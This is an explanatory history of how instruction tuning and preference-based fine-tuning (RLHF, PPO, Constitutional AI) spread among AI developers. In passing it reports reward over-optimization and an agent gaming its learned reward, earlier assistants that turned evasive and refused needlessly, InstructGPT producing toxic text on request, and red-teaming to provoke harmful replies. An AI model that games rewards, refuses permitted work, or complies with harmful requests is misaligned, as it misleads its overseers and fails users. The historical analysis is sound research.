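# How instruction tuning and preference-based fine-tuning spread among AI developers

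## Fine-tuning on demonstrations and preferences, and how methods spread

A language model is a neural network that predicts text. Given a passage, it assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next, and a chatbot writes its reply by using those probabilities to pick one token after another. A *base model* has been trained only to make these predictions. *Post-training* is the further training that turns a base model into an assistant. It includes *instruction tuning*, which uses written examples of good answers, and *preference-based fine-tuning*, which uses records of which of two replies someone judged better. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, is the best-known way to use such preferences.

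A few laboratories developed instruction tuning and preference-based fine-tuning between 2017 and 2022, and almost every developer of language models now uses some version of them. The methods spread through published papers, people who changed employers, downloadable models, shared datasets and the practice of training one model on another's replies. To follow this spread, readers need to know the methods' ingredients, because a developer can share or withhold each one.

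### What a base model does with a question

Base models continue whatever text they are given. Lambert (2026), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives an example from Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model from Meta, with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model supplied George W. Bush and then continued with other topics, including the governor of Florida, a law on internet gambling and a treaty on plant varieties. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant that the Allen Institute for AI built on Llama 3.1, gave Bush's name and the dates of his two terms, then stopped.

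Given a request, a base model may fail in a different way, by producing more text of the same kind instead of an answer. According to Fortune (2022), GPT-3, OpenAI's base model of 2020, might well respond to a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old with more phrases of the same sort. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives similar examples, picked to illustrate the problem. A request in French for a short story about a time-travelling frog drew three more story assignments, and a question about the purpose of a list in some computer code drew four multiple-choice options and no answer. These are reasonable predictions, since on the web one exercise often follows another. The paper adds that GPT-3 did answer the code question about half the time, so it had some of the ability but used it unreliably.

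Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI, made the same point in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), saying that predicting the next word is very different from doing the task a user wants. Skilled users could narrow this gap by putting worked examples into the prompt, but post-training narrows it for everyone. In *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), OpenAI described the effect as unlocking capabilities that GPT-3 already had. It reasoned that fine-tuning used less than 2 percent of the computation and data of the original training, and so could teach the model little that was new. Lambert holds a similar view and cites two versions of OLMoE Instruct, a small model from the Allen Institute. Little changed between them besides the post-training, and the average score on popular benchmarks rose from 35 to 48.

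If that view is right, a developer needs a strong base model before post-training helps much, but a developer who has one can get a large improvement with little extra computing.

### Stage one: instruction tuning

OpenAI trained InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, with a three-stage pipeline that became standard. In the first stage, writers produce demonstrations, which are the answers a good assistant would give to a set of prompts. Software then puts each prompt and answer into a fixed format, the chat template, which uses special tokens to mark where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. The model has to learn this format too.

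Training adjusts the model so that the written answer becomes more probable. For a prompt x and an answer made of tokens y₁, y₂, … yₙ, the loss (the quantity that training pushes down) is the negative log-likelihood of the answer:

loss = − [ log P(y₁ | x) + log P(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁) ]

Each term is the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token the writer used, after the prompt and the earlier tokens of the answer. A token with a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, one with 0.5 adds 0.7, and one with 0.01 adds 4.6, so low-probability tokens cause most of the change.

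This is the same loss used in ordinary pretraining, except that, as Lambert explains, the software masks the prompt so that the model learns only from predicting the answers. A developer who can train a base model therefore already has nearly all the tools for this stage and lacks only the examples.

Training a model to copy demonstrations has limits. Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model on their demonstrations for 16 passes. After the first pass, it got worse at predicting demonstrations it had not seen, which usually means training has gone on too long, but people's ratings of its replies kept improving. Predicting a writer's exact words is therefore an imperfect measure of usefulness. The loss also penalizes every departure from the written answer, though many other answers might be as good, and the training includes no examples of bad replies to avoid.

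### Stage two: the reward model

Comparisons supply that missing information. The instruction-tuned model generates several replies to one prompt, and a person ranks them. OpenAI's raters saw four to nine replies at a time, which gives 6 to 36 pairwise comparisons per prompt. A second model, the *reward model*, then learns to predict the rankings. It is usually a language model whose final layer outputs a single score for the whole reply instead of probabilities for the next token.

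The link between scores and choices comes from the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons. It assumes that each item has some positive strength, and that a judge picks A over B with probability equal to A's strength divided by the sum of the two. If one writes each strength as the exponential of a score r, the formula becomes

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid( r(A) − r(B) ) = 1 / ( 1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))) )

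When two replies have equal scores, raters split evenly between them. A gap of 1 means that about 73 percent of judgments favour the higher-scoring reply, a gap of 2 about 88 percent, and a gap of 3 about 95 percent. Adding 10 to every score would leave these percentages unchanged, so the zero point is arbitrary. Ouyang and colleagues set it by shifting the scores so that the human demonstrations averaged 0.

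To fit the reward model, a developer minimises − log sigmoid( r(chosen) − r(rejected) ) over all the comparisons. The loss is 0.31 when the model scores the chosen reply 1 point higher than the rejected one, and 1.31 when it scores the chosen reply 1 point lower. In the second case, training moves the two scores towards the right order.

Lambert calls the formula a useful approximation rather than a law of nature. It can't represent differences in taste, because it gives each reply a single score for all raters. If half the raters like short answers and the other half like long ones, the fitted scores come out about equal, as if nobody cared about length. OpenAI's raters agreed with one another on only about 73 percent of comparisons. In a test by Ouyang and colleagues, reward models predicted 72 percent of the choices made by raters whose comparisons they were trained on and 70 percent of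 those made by new raters. The small drop suggests that the scores captured something the raters shared. But all of those raters were hired through the same process, and a developer who reuses their comparisons also adopts that group's tastes.

### Stage three: reinforcement learning against the reward model

With a scorer in hand, training no longer needs a person to judge each reply. The instruction-tuned model receives a prompt and generates a reply, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring replies become more likely. What the algorithm maximises is

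average of r(x, y) − β × KL( new model ‖ starting model )

Here y is a reply that the new model generates to prompt x, and β is a positive number that the developer sets. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. One computes it by dividing each reply's probability under the new model by its probability under the starting model, then averaging the logarithm of that ratio over replies the new model generates. It is zero when the two models are identical.

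If β is 0.1, for example, and training has made a reply 1,000 times more likely than it was at the start, the reply incurs a penalty of 0.69 points, which is β times the natural logarithm of 1,000 (about 6.9). On the Bradley-Terry scale, a gap of 0.69 points between two replies means that raters would prefer the higher-scoring one by two to one. If β were 1, the same shift would incur a penalty of 6.9 points, which hardly any improvement in score could offset.

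The penalty keeps the model's output close to the kind of text that the reward model scores reliably. The reward model only approximates human preferences. It was trained on a limited set of comparisons, mostly between replies from models close to the starting one, and its scores for text unlike those replies are unreliable. Reinforcement learning pursues high scores even where they are wrong, so without the penalty, it can produce text that the reward model rates highly but people dislike, a failure known as over-optimization.

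OpenAI needed another restraint because reinforcement learning lowered the model's results on some public tests of reading comprehension and translation, a loss that researchers call an alignment tax. Ouyang and colleagues recovered most of the loss by mixing the original pretraining text into this stage. Raising β instead lowered the reward considerably and never fully restored the test results. This mattered to OpenAI because developers are less likely to adopt an alignment technique that makes models worse at tasks people value. Cheap methods with a low alignment tax should therefore spread furthest.

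*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), by John Schulman and colleagues, introduced PPO, the usual algorithm for this stage. Schulman also co-wrote the InstructGPT paper. PPO works in rounds. In each round, the model generates a batch of replies, and the reward model scores them. Another network, the value function, estimates how good a result to expect at each token. The token's *advantage* is the actual result minus the expected one. PPO raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of the others.

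A single noisy batch could change the model too much. PPO therefore compares each token's new probability with its probability when the batch was made, and clips the ratio to a narrow band, say from 0.8 to 1.2. Once a good token has become 1.2 times as likely, raising its probability further brings no further gain in that round. Clipping limits how far the model moves in one round, but many small changes can still add up to a large one, so the divergence penalty limits the total change.

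PPO is awkward to run because it needs four networks at once: the model in training, a frozen copy of its starting point, the reward model and the value function. Much later work removes some of them. Group Relative Policy Optimization, from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, removes the value function by comparing several replies to the same prompt, and direct preference optimization (DPO) removes both the reward model and the reinforcement learning. Lambert also reports that many developers now switch off the divergence penalty when they train on verifiable rewards, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct.

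### What each stage requires

OpenAI's 2022 project gives a sense of scale for a model of GPT-3's size.

| Stage | Starting point | Data | Human work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning | Base model | About 13,000 prompts with answers | Writing demonstrations |
| Reward model | Instruction-tuned model | About 33,000 prompts, each with 4 to 9 replies | Ranking replies |
| Reinforcement learning | Instruction-tuned model and reward model | About 31,000 prompts, no answers | None |

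OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to do the human work, through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the data company Scale AI. It screened them, gave them detailed instructions and answered their questions in a shared chat room. Other developers can hire through the same companies, but they can less easily get the instructions or OpenAI's many answers about hard cases.

Prompts are surprisingly hard to obtain. Most of OpenAI's came from customers trying earlier versions of the model in a web interface, and a developer without users can't collect them this way. OpenAI also lacked suitable prompts at first. Ouyang and colleagues report that customers of plain GPT-3 seldom typed instructions, so the contractors wrote the first batch.

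Fine-tuning the largest model took far less computation than training GPT-3 in the first place. Instruction tuning took 4.9 petaflop/s-days (a unit of total computation) and reinforcement learning took 60, compared with 3,640 for GPT-3's original training. As Türkoğlu points out in *Large Language Models* (2026), these figures cover only training computation, not the labels.

They also leave out the search for a working recipe, which can take far more computation than using the recipe. Lambert estimates that developing a recipe takes 10 to 100 times as much computation as the last few training runs. The Tülu 3 team, which included Lambert, ran roughly a thousand or more experiments and evaluations on smaller models before settling on a recipe. Final runs have grown too. The Allen Institute continued its best reinforcement learning run for Olmo 3, a 2025 model, for 21 days on 224 processors.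 Trying four learning rates (the size of each training step) in the instruction-tuning stage alone had earlier occupied 1,024 processors for 36 hours. A published learning rate can spare the next developer a good part of such a search.

### Measuring diffusion: the case of GPT-3

The fullest attempt to measure how a language-model advance spreads concerns base models. Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (2022), by Ben Cottier, defines diffusion as an actor's acquiring some existing artifact of AI research, where an artifact may be a trained model, a dataset, a piece of code or an idea about algorithms. Cottier sorts the ways this happens into four mechanisms:

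- Open publication: the original developer makes the artifact public, or permits someone else to.
- Replication: another developer trains a model of identical architecture from scratch and gets within 2 percent of the original's performance on the same benchmarks.
- Incremental research: another developer makes a fairly small change to a known method and ends up with something comparable or better.
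- Multiple discovery: two developers reach the same idea independently.

The last of these is strictly an alternative to diffusion. Cottier includes it because it helps show what a decision to publish or withhold changed. If a second laboratory was about to find the same thing, secrecy would have caused little delay. For GPT-3, Cottier estimates that without publication another actor would have needed about six months (plausibly 1 to 18) to discover either a model of that ability or the scaling laws behind it. The study excludes leaks and espionage because they did not seem to have played a part.

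Cottier examined nine models in detail and dated the milestones from GPT-3's publication in May 2020. DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, after 7 months, and outsiders could obtain an equally good one, Meta's OPT-175B, after 23 months. Both figures depend on definitions. The first counts to when DeepMind built Gopher, which it published a year later. The second treats OPT-175B as equal to GPT-3, although it was on average about 2 percent less accurate on 14 benchmarks, which just meets the threshold for equality. It also treats OPT-175B as available, although researchers had to apply to Meta for the weights (the trained parameters).

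By Cottier's account, the main obstacle to building a model like GPT-3 was computing power, followed by engineering expertise. Datasets and ideas were much smaller obstacles, because data was comparatively cheap and most of the ideas were already public. Cottier estimates that the final training run cost about $12 million for GPT-3 and $1.7 million for OPT-175B two years later, largely because chips had improved. Publicity about GPT-3's abilities did the most to speed up other developers, ahead of donated computing and open-source software. DeepMind and Google already had the engineers and the machines, but before GPT-3 they seem to have lacked the conviction that such a model would be worth the money.

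Smaller disclosures also mattered. EleutherAI, a volunteer research collective, copied GPT-3's published settings for its own model instead of searching for new ones, which Cottier estimates saved about a month. Cottier calls the general pattern a *diffusion cascade*, in which datasets, tools, smaller models and details of method spread first and make it easier for others to build the large model that its owner has kept private.

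These estimates are careful guesses from few cases. Many span a factor of ten, and most of the research ended in August 2022, before ChatGPT. Applying them to fine-tuning also takes some care, because post-training GPT-3 took under 2 percent of the computing used to train GPT-3 itself. The largest obstacle in Cottier's account is therefore minor for anyone who already has a base model. Those without one still face that obstacle, because they must first obtain a base model. A university group in 2021 could read about RLHF but had no model of GPT-3's size to try it on. Cottier estimates that once OPT-175B and similar models became available in 2022, hundreds to thousands of people had the means to run one on their own.

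The definition of replication fits fine-tuning poorly, too. Fine-tuning starts from existing weights rather than from scratch, and a tuned assistant's quality is partly a matter of raters' opinion, where a 2 percent margin has no clear meaning. Most work that built on InstructGPT's pipeline looks like incremental research, because developers used a different base model, new data and often a changed algorithm.

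### Channels for fine-tuning methods

Cottier uses "mechanism" to mean the way an actor comes to have an artifact. For fine-tuning, it also helps to ask what moves from one developer to another. Papers provide the formulas and some of the settings, and six other channels also matter.

- Staff. People who change employers bring judgment that papers leave out, such as how to instruct raters or how to recognise a failing run. By the time the InstructGPT paper appeared, two of its authors had left OpenAI, Amanda Askell for the AI developer Anthropic and Paul Christiano for the Alignment Research Center, a research non-profit.
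- Contractors. Data companies such as Scale AI sell the work of writers and raters, and their experience with one client can benefit the next.
- Open weights. A downloadable base model removes the need for pretraining. A downloadable assistant goes further and hands over the results of somebody else's post-training, whether or not the recipient understands how it was done.
- Datasets. Shared demonstrations and comparisons replace the writers and raters. They also pass on those people's preferences and mistakes.
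- Code. Open-source training libraries spare a developer the work of building PPO's four-network arrangement, and their default settings circulate with them.
- Model outputs. A developer can collect the replies of an existing assistant and use them as demonstrations, a form of *distillation*. Most of the roughly one million examples in Tülu 3's instruction-tuning stage came from other models, among them OpenAI's GPT-4o.

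These channels spread different things. Developers can learn a method from a paper, but they don't get any trained behaviour from it. They can copy behaviour by training on another model's outputs, without learning the method that produced it. For example, a developer can train on an assistant's polite refusals without collecting any preference comparisons. Two companies may therefore run the same pipeline and get assistants with different habits, or share habits despite using mostly different techniques. Anyone asking whether an alignment method has spread needs to specify whether they mean the technique or the behaviour.

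No single record covers all the channels, and the evidence that exists is of several kinds:

- First-hand accounts from researchers can reveal why a team chose a method and whom it learned from, subject to memory and self-interest.
- Developers' technical reports establish what a company states that it used. They seldom reveal where the idea came from, and silence in a report is weak evidence of absence.
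- Mathematical derivations and controlled comparisons can establish whether a simpler method does the same job, and so whether merit alone could explain a switch.
- Public reproductions test whether the published description is enough for an outsider to get the result.
- Repository records trace the lineage of shared models and datasets in large numbers, but only as far as people upload their work and label it honestly.
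- Behavioural tests can detect whether assistants from different developers refuse, flatter or err alike. They cannot by themselves tell a shared method from shared data.

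## Where the methods came from, 2017 to 2022

Preference-based fine-tuning started with simulated robots and old video games. Reinforcement learning needs a reward to maximise, and for many tasks nobody can write a formula for one. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, learned the reward from people's choices instead. Contractors watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the one in which the software agent did better. A neural network, the forerunner of today's reward models, learned to predict these choices by assigning a reward to each moment of a clip. The Bradley-Terry formula turned the two clips' total rewards into the probability that a person would choose each one. Meanwhile, the agent trained on the predicted rewards, and the contractors compared clips of its latest behaviour.

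The method needed little human feedback. With 700 comparisons per task, agents that never saw the true reward came close to the results of ordinary reinforcement learning on eight robotics tasks. Results were mixed on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each. In the racing game Enduro, human feedback beat a standard algorithm trained on the game's own score, because raters rewarded any progress towards passing other cars. In Q*bert, the agent never got past the first level. The researchers also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, a task with no ready-made reward, using 900 comparisons and less than an hour of their own time. They estimated that an Atari experiment cost about $25 in computing and $36 in labour at the US minimum wage. Each result with human raters came from a single training run, so the individual scores are weak evidence, but together they were good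 evidence that the approach was affordable.

Christiano and colleagues write that their 2017 paper followed the same basic approach as Riad Akrour and colleagues, who had tried it in 2012 and 2014 on much simpler problems. The 2017 paper applied it at a larger scale. Staff of both OpenAI and DeepMind co-wrote the paper, so two of the leading laboratories had the method from the start.

In one experiment, the reward network learned only from clips gathered at the beginning of training, and it captured only part of the goal. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to endless rallies. The team concluded that people had to keep judging the agent's behaviour as it changed, a practice that later projects partly dropped.

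### From games to summaries

Two years later, OpenAI applied the method to text. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues started from a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3. For each passage, contractors from Scale AI read four continuations and chose the best. The team trained the model with PPO and added a penalty for drifting from the starting model, an idea they took from earlier work by Natasha Jaques and colleagues. Most of the pipeline that later produced InstructGPT was in print by September 2019.

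Preference-based fine-tuning worked well for simple matters of style. Raters preferred text from a model tuned on 5,000 human comparisons to the untuned model's text 88 percent of the time when the aim was a positive tone, and 86 percent when it was vivid description. The method worked less well for summaries. Models tuned on 60,000 comparisons became what the researchers called "smart copiers", which copied whole sentences from the article and skipped the irrelevant opening. Raters liked these summaries better than ones people had written, but no better than a baseline that copied the first three sentences.

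The algorithm worked as intended, but the raters' judgments were probably the source of the problem. The raters had instructions to penalise inaccuracy but none about copying, and some seem to have treated copied sentences as a quick sign that a summary was accurate. The researchers agreed with one another on the best option about 60 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent expected by chance. They agreed with the raters only 38 percent of the time on tone and 46 percent on summaries of Reddit posts.

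Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, therefore put much of their effort into the raters. They gave new raters detailed instructions, answered questions in a shared chat room and sent regular comments on each person's work. They also switched from collecting judgments continuously during training to collecting them in large batches, which simplified the process. When choosing between two summaries, raters now agreed with researchers 77 percent of the time, about as often as researchers agreed with one another (73 percent).

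The team collected 64,832 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. Raters preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model tuned on these comparisons to the posters' own summaries 61 percent of the time. For a model ten times larger, trained only to imitate the posters' summaries, the figure was 43 percent. Some of the advantage came from length, since the tuned models wrote longer summaries and raters preferred summaries that covered more of the post. Length explained about a third of the gap between the team's larger tuned model, with 6.7 billion parameters, and imitation. After correcting for length, raters still preferred that model's summaries to the human ones about 65 percent of the time.

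In 2019 OpenAI released code for a small version of the system and some of the human labels, and in 2020 it released the full set of summary comparisons. Outsiders could have built on these releases. At least one other group developed a similar method independently. In 2019 Florian Böhm and colleagues trained a reward model on human ratings of 2,500 news summaries and used it for reinforcement learning. Ziegler and colleagues describe that work as concurrent with their own.

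### Instruction tuning in 2021

The other line of work used existing public datasets and needed no raters. Researchers in natural language processing had spent years building these datasets for particular tasks, such as translation, answering questions about a passage or judging whether a film review is favourable. In 2021 several groups rewrote them as instructions with answers, trained a model on many of them at once and tested it on kinds of task it had not been trained on.

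In April 2021, Mishra, Khashabi and colleagues published *Cross-Task Generalization via Natural Language Crowdsourcing Instructions*, which collected the instructions that dataset builders had written for their crowdworkers, including warnings and examples of bad answers. The resulting dataset, Natural Instructions, has 61 tasks and 193,000 examples. A small model that received the instructions did 19 percent better on unseen tasks than one that didn't, and it kept improving as the number of training tasks grew. The same month, Ruiqi Zhong and colleagues took a similar approach in *Adapting Language Models for Zero-shot Learning by Meta-tuning*, rewriting 43 classification datasets as questions.

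In September 2021, Wei, Bosma and colleagues at Google introduced FLAN in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*. They wrote ten instruction templates for each of 62 public datasets, trained a model with 137 billion parameters on the mixture, and coined the term "instruction tuning". Without any worked examples in the prompt, FLAN beat GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets. To make sure the tasks were new to the model, the team sorted the datasets into clusters and left the whole cluster it was testing out of training. The tuning took about 60 hours on 128 cores of Google's specialised chips.

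In October 2021, *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (Sanh, Webson and colleagues, 2021) introduced T0, a model from BigScience, an open collaboration in which the company Hugging Face played a large part. T0 had 11 billion parameters. It matched or beat GPT-3, which was 16 times larger, on 9 of 11 datasets from kinds of task that T0 had not been trained on.

FLAN and T0 look like a clear case of multiple discovery, Cottier's term for two developers reaching the same idea independently. Sanh and colleagues, who developed T0, call FLAN concurrent work that "shares largely the same method". They could hardly have copied it in a month, since their prompts came from 36 contributors at 24 institutions in eight countries. They also used a different kind of neural network, whereas someone copying FLAN would more likely have started from its design. Some of their findings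 conflicted with Google's. Instruction tuning worsened performance on new tasks for FLAN's models of 8 billion parameters or fewer, while the T0 team saw gains with only 3 billion.

The groups did have connections, though. Wei and colleagues discuss both of the April papers as recent work, and the T0 team thanks Zhong for early discussions. T0 was built from a version of Google's T5 model that Brian Lester of the FLAN team had helped to adapt, and Colin Raffel of the T0 team had led the original T5 work. The FLAN team thanks Ellie Pavlick for comments on the design of the study. In the same year, Pavlick wrote a paper with Albert Webson, a lead author of T0, on whether models really understand their prompts. The two teams shared reading, some tools and a few acquaintances, but none of this is evidence that either passed the idea to the other.

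Both teams seem to have independently taken the same next step from a shared starting point. That shared starting point made no practical difference to the method's spread. If Google had kept FLAN secret, the T0 paper would still have made the method public a month later, along with trained models and over 2,000 prompts that anyone could download. In preference training, by contrast, a small set of people published the main steps towards general assistants, apart from those by Böhm's group, so tracing where the method went next requires following those people's careers.

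### From OpenAI to Anthropic

Former OpenAI staff, including Dario Amodei, a co-author of the preference papers of 2017, 2019 and 2020, founded Anthropic in 2021. Tom Brown, a co-author of the first two papers, also joined. In December the company published *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021), which proposed that an aligned assistant should be helpful, honest and harmless. Eight of its 22 authors had also co-written the GPT-3 paper. Because Anthropic employed some of the people who had built OpenAI's large models and trained them on preferences, it did not need to work out from publications how this had been done.

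Staff moved in other directions too. Jan Leike worked at DeepMind in 2017 and by 2022 was one of the two leaders of OpenAI's InstructGPT team. Geoffrey Irving, an author of OpenAI's 2019 paper, went to DeepMind and became a senior author on its assistant Sparrow. Paul Christiano stayed at OpenAI long enough to co-write all four main preference papers from 2017 to InstructGPT, and later defended the work against critics of its effect on safety. Leike and John Schulman, the lead author of the PPO paper, both joined Anthropic in 2024.

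Askell and colleagues also compared ways of training models for the three aims: imitating good examples, sorting replies into good and bad, and ranking replies from better to worse. Ranking did much better than imitation, and its advantage often grew with model size. Sorting did about as well as imitation. These results gave Anthropic its own evidence that comparisons were worth the expense of collecting them.

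*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, by Yuntao Bai and colleagues, appeared in April 2022 and describes two sets of comparisons that Anthropic collected. For the first, crowdworkers asked the model for help and chose the more helpful of two replies. For the second, they tried to provoke the model into harmful replies, a practice known as red teaming, and judged which reply was more harmful. Anthropic later made these comparisons public.

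Anthropic's researchers mostly let the crowdworkers decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant. They set honesty aside because they thought techniques other than pure human feedback might teach it better. Models trained only on the helpfulness data were far easier to provoke into harmful responses than models trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data. The two aims conflict, since a model can always avoid harm by refusing to help. Keeping the data separate let the researchers choose how much of each kind to use.

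### InstructGPT

OpenAI's own assistant paper had come out a month earlier, in March 2022. In it, Ouyang and colleagues adopted the three aims from Anthropic's paper, published about three months before. Amanda Askell, who had left OpenAI for Anthropic, is an author of both papers.

The two companies trained for different goals, however. While producing InstructGPT's training data, OpenAI's contractors prioritized helpfulness to the user over truthfulness and harmlessness. In the final evaluations they reversed the order. OpenAI explains that it cared most about truthfulness and harmlessness, but that training for them would have required difficult decisions about when a model should refuse. As a result, InstructGPT followed most instructions even when doing so could cause harm. When told to be as biased as possible, it wrote more toxic text than GPT-3 did. Both companies were using the terms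 "helpful, honest and harmless" before either had a model that reliably met that description.

OpenAI used only about 40 contractors as raters. It chose them partly by how well they agreed with its researchers about which text was sensitive and which reply was better, with a rough cutoff of 75 percent agreement on each. Of the 19 who answered a survey, 22 percent were Filipino, 22 percent Bangladeshi and 17 percent American, and about three quarters were under 35. In most cases, OpenAI paid only one rater to judge each comparison.

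Across its three training sets, OpenAI shifted from prompts written by contractors to real requests from customers as people used its early models. Contractors wrote 11,295 of the 12,725 prompts with demonstrations, and customers supplied the other 1,430. In the comparison data, customers supplied 26,584 prompts and contractors wrote 6,623. All 31,144 prompts for reinforcement learning came from customers.

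The best-known result is that raters preferred the replies of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3 with 175 billion. They preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85 percent of the time (plus or minus 3), or 71 percent (plus or minus 4) when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. Secondary accounts sometimes mistakenly apply the 85 percent figure to the small model. The evidence for the small model is less direct. Raters compared both it and the original GPT-3 with a third model, a large GPT-3 tuned on demonstrations alone, and the small model did better against the third model than the original GPT-3 did.

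The prompts in these tests came from customers whose data OpenAI had kept out of training. A second group of raters, who had produced none of the training data, had similar preferences to the first. On tasks that required the model to stick to a given text, InstructGPT made things up 21 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3, but it showed no significant improvement on two tests of social bias.

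Ouyang and colleagues also compared the two lines of research by fine-tuning one copy of the large GPT-3 on FLAN's data and another on T0's. Raters preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN version 78 percent of the time and to the T0 version 79 percent of the time, probably because of the choice of tasks. Public datasets favour questions with answers that a computer can check, but only about 18 percent of OpenAI's customers' requests were for classification or question answering, while about 57 percent were for open-ended writing and brainstorming. The test favoured InstructGPT, since its training prompts came from the same customer base as the test prompts. Still, the result gave other developers a reason to think that existing public datasets would not be enough for a general assistant.

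The drawback showed up on public benchmarks. The table shows how the 175-billion-parameter models scored with no worked examples in the prompt. SQuAD and DROP test reading comprehension, and HellaSwag tests common sense. Higher scores are better.

| Benchmark | GPT-3 | Demonstrations only | Reinforcement learning, no pretraining text | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
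| DROP | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| French to English | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| HellaSwag | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 |

Mixing pretraining text into the final reinforcement learning stage recovered most of the performance lost on SQuAD and translation, and InstructGPT ended up ahead of GPT-3 on HellaSwag. It recovered very little on DROP, where most of the loss had already appeared after fine-tuning on demonstrations, so reinforcement learning was not the main cause. When the prompt included worked examples, InstructGPT matched GPT-3 on SQuAD and came within two points of it on DROP. OpenAI's description of RLHF as having a low alignment tax is fair for most of these tests, but a developer whose users needed DROP-like reasoning over a passage, without examples, could reasonably have disagreed.

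### Written rules and AI feedback

By the end of 2022, DeepMind and Anthropic had both published methods that made the standards for good behaviour more explicit. In September, Amelia Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind described Sparrow, a chat assistant that could search the web for evidence. The team wrote 23 rules for it, such as not pretending to be human. Raters chose the best of several replies, as in other RLHF projects, but they also tried to trick Sparrow into breaking one rule at a time. A separate model learned from those attempts to predict when a reply broke a rule, and its predictions became part of the reward. When raters tried to trick Sparrow, it still broke the rules about 8 percent of the time.

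Anthropic went further in December with a method that used no human raters to judge harm. *Constitutional AI* (2022) begins with an assistant trained only on human comparisons of helpfulness, so it will answer almost any request. Anthropic's researchers chose the "constitution", a short list of principles in ordinary English.

1. Researchers give the assistant a prompt meant to draw out a harmful reply, and the assistant usually obliges.
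2. They add a request to criticise that reply in the light of one of the principles, picked at random. A typical request is to point out anything harmful, unethical, dangerous or illegal.
3. They ask the assistant to rewrite the reply so that it deals with the criticism. Steps 2 and 3 can repeat several times with different principles.
4. They fine-tune a pretrained model on the final rewrites, mixed with helpful replies to ordinary prompts. This is instruction tuning on demonstrations that a model wrote.
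5. The newly tuned model writes two replies to each harmful prompt. A language model then reads both, together with a principle, and indicates which one fits the principle better. The probabilities it gives to the two options become the label, so a pair might count as 80 percent in favour of the first reply.
6. These AI comparisons about harm join the human comparisons about helpfulness. A reward model learns from both, and reinforcement learning continues as in RLHF.

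A user might ask how to get into a neighbour's wireless network, and the model might first recommend a program for doing so. The model then criticises this reply because the intrusion would invade the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal, and writes a new reply in which it declines and explains why. Anthropic used this method partly because its earlier models had become evasive, since crowdworkers tended to reward any reply that avoided a harmful topic. It wanted the new models to give reasons when they refused.

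People still wrote the principles and many of the prompts, and their comparisons of helpfulness shaped both the starting assistant and the final reward model. But *Constitutional AI* put many of their judgments about harm into a page or two of text that another developer can copy, edit or replace, whereas RLHF spreads those judgments over thousands of comparisons and over instructions that a company may never release. The method also costs less to repeat, since anyone with a capable model can generate new comparisons without hiring raters. Other developers later adopted AI feedback in various forms. The drawback is that the judging model's own tendencies affect how it applies every principle, and a developer who uses that model for feedback takes on those tendencies too.

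### What ChatGPT told other developers

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, about two weeks before *Constitutional AI* appeared. OpenAI said it had used the same methods as for InstructGPT, with small changes in how it collected data. Trainers now wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant. Chat had made up only 8.4 percent of the customer prompts that OpenAI sorted by type for InstructGPT. ChatGPT was free to use, and according to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, it passed a million users in five days.

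Very little of this was technically new. The InstructGPT paper had been out for almost nine months, and Anthropic and DeepMind had both trained assistants on human feedback, though neither had opened one to the general public. In December they learned how many people wanted such an assistant. Companies with no such work under way learned which of the many published ways to improve a language model was worth paying for.

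ChatGPT was far more famous than GPT-3, so its publicity very likely sped up work on post-training, just as, by Cottier's account, GPT-3's publicity had sped up work on base models. It is harder to determine how much of ChatGPT's success came from post-training, because it also launched with a newer base model than the original GPT-3, a simple chat window and free access. Other developers could see that the combination worked, but copying all of it, including RLHF, was the safe choice because they didn't know which parts mattered.

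### What the papers leave out

Papers record when a team published, which can be long after it had the result. OpenAI's customers were already using a model tuned on demonstrations while the company gathered data for the InstructGPT paper. DeepMind held back its Gopher model for about a year. Another laboratory could have tried preference training on a language model in 2018, and either abandoned it or made it work, without publishing anything. The papers therefore support the claim that OpenAI was among the first to publish on RLHF for language models, but not that it was the first to use it.

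Revisions make the order of events even harder to establish, because readers can't tell from a paper's final text what the team knew when it chose its method. The FLAN paper dates from September 2021, but its current text discusses T0, which came out in October, and cites the InstructGPT paper of 2022. The paper by Mishra and colleagues first appeared in April 2021 but now describes FLAN as concurrent work.

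Author lists help trace where people worked, but they are much less useful for tracing ideas. Several of these papers also list who did what, but that doesn't show where an idea came from. FLAN's contribution list credits Maarten Bosma with conceiving the original idea, but doesn't mention what Bosma had been reading or who Bosma had been talking to at the time.

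## What developers' own reports say they adopted

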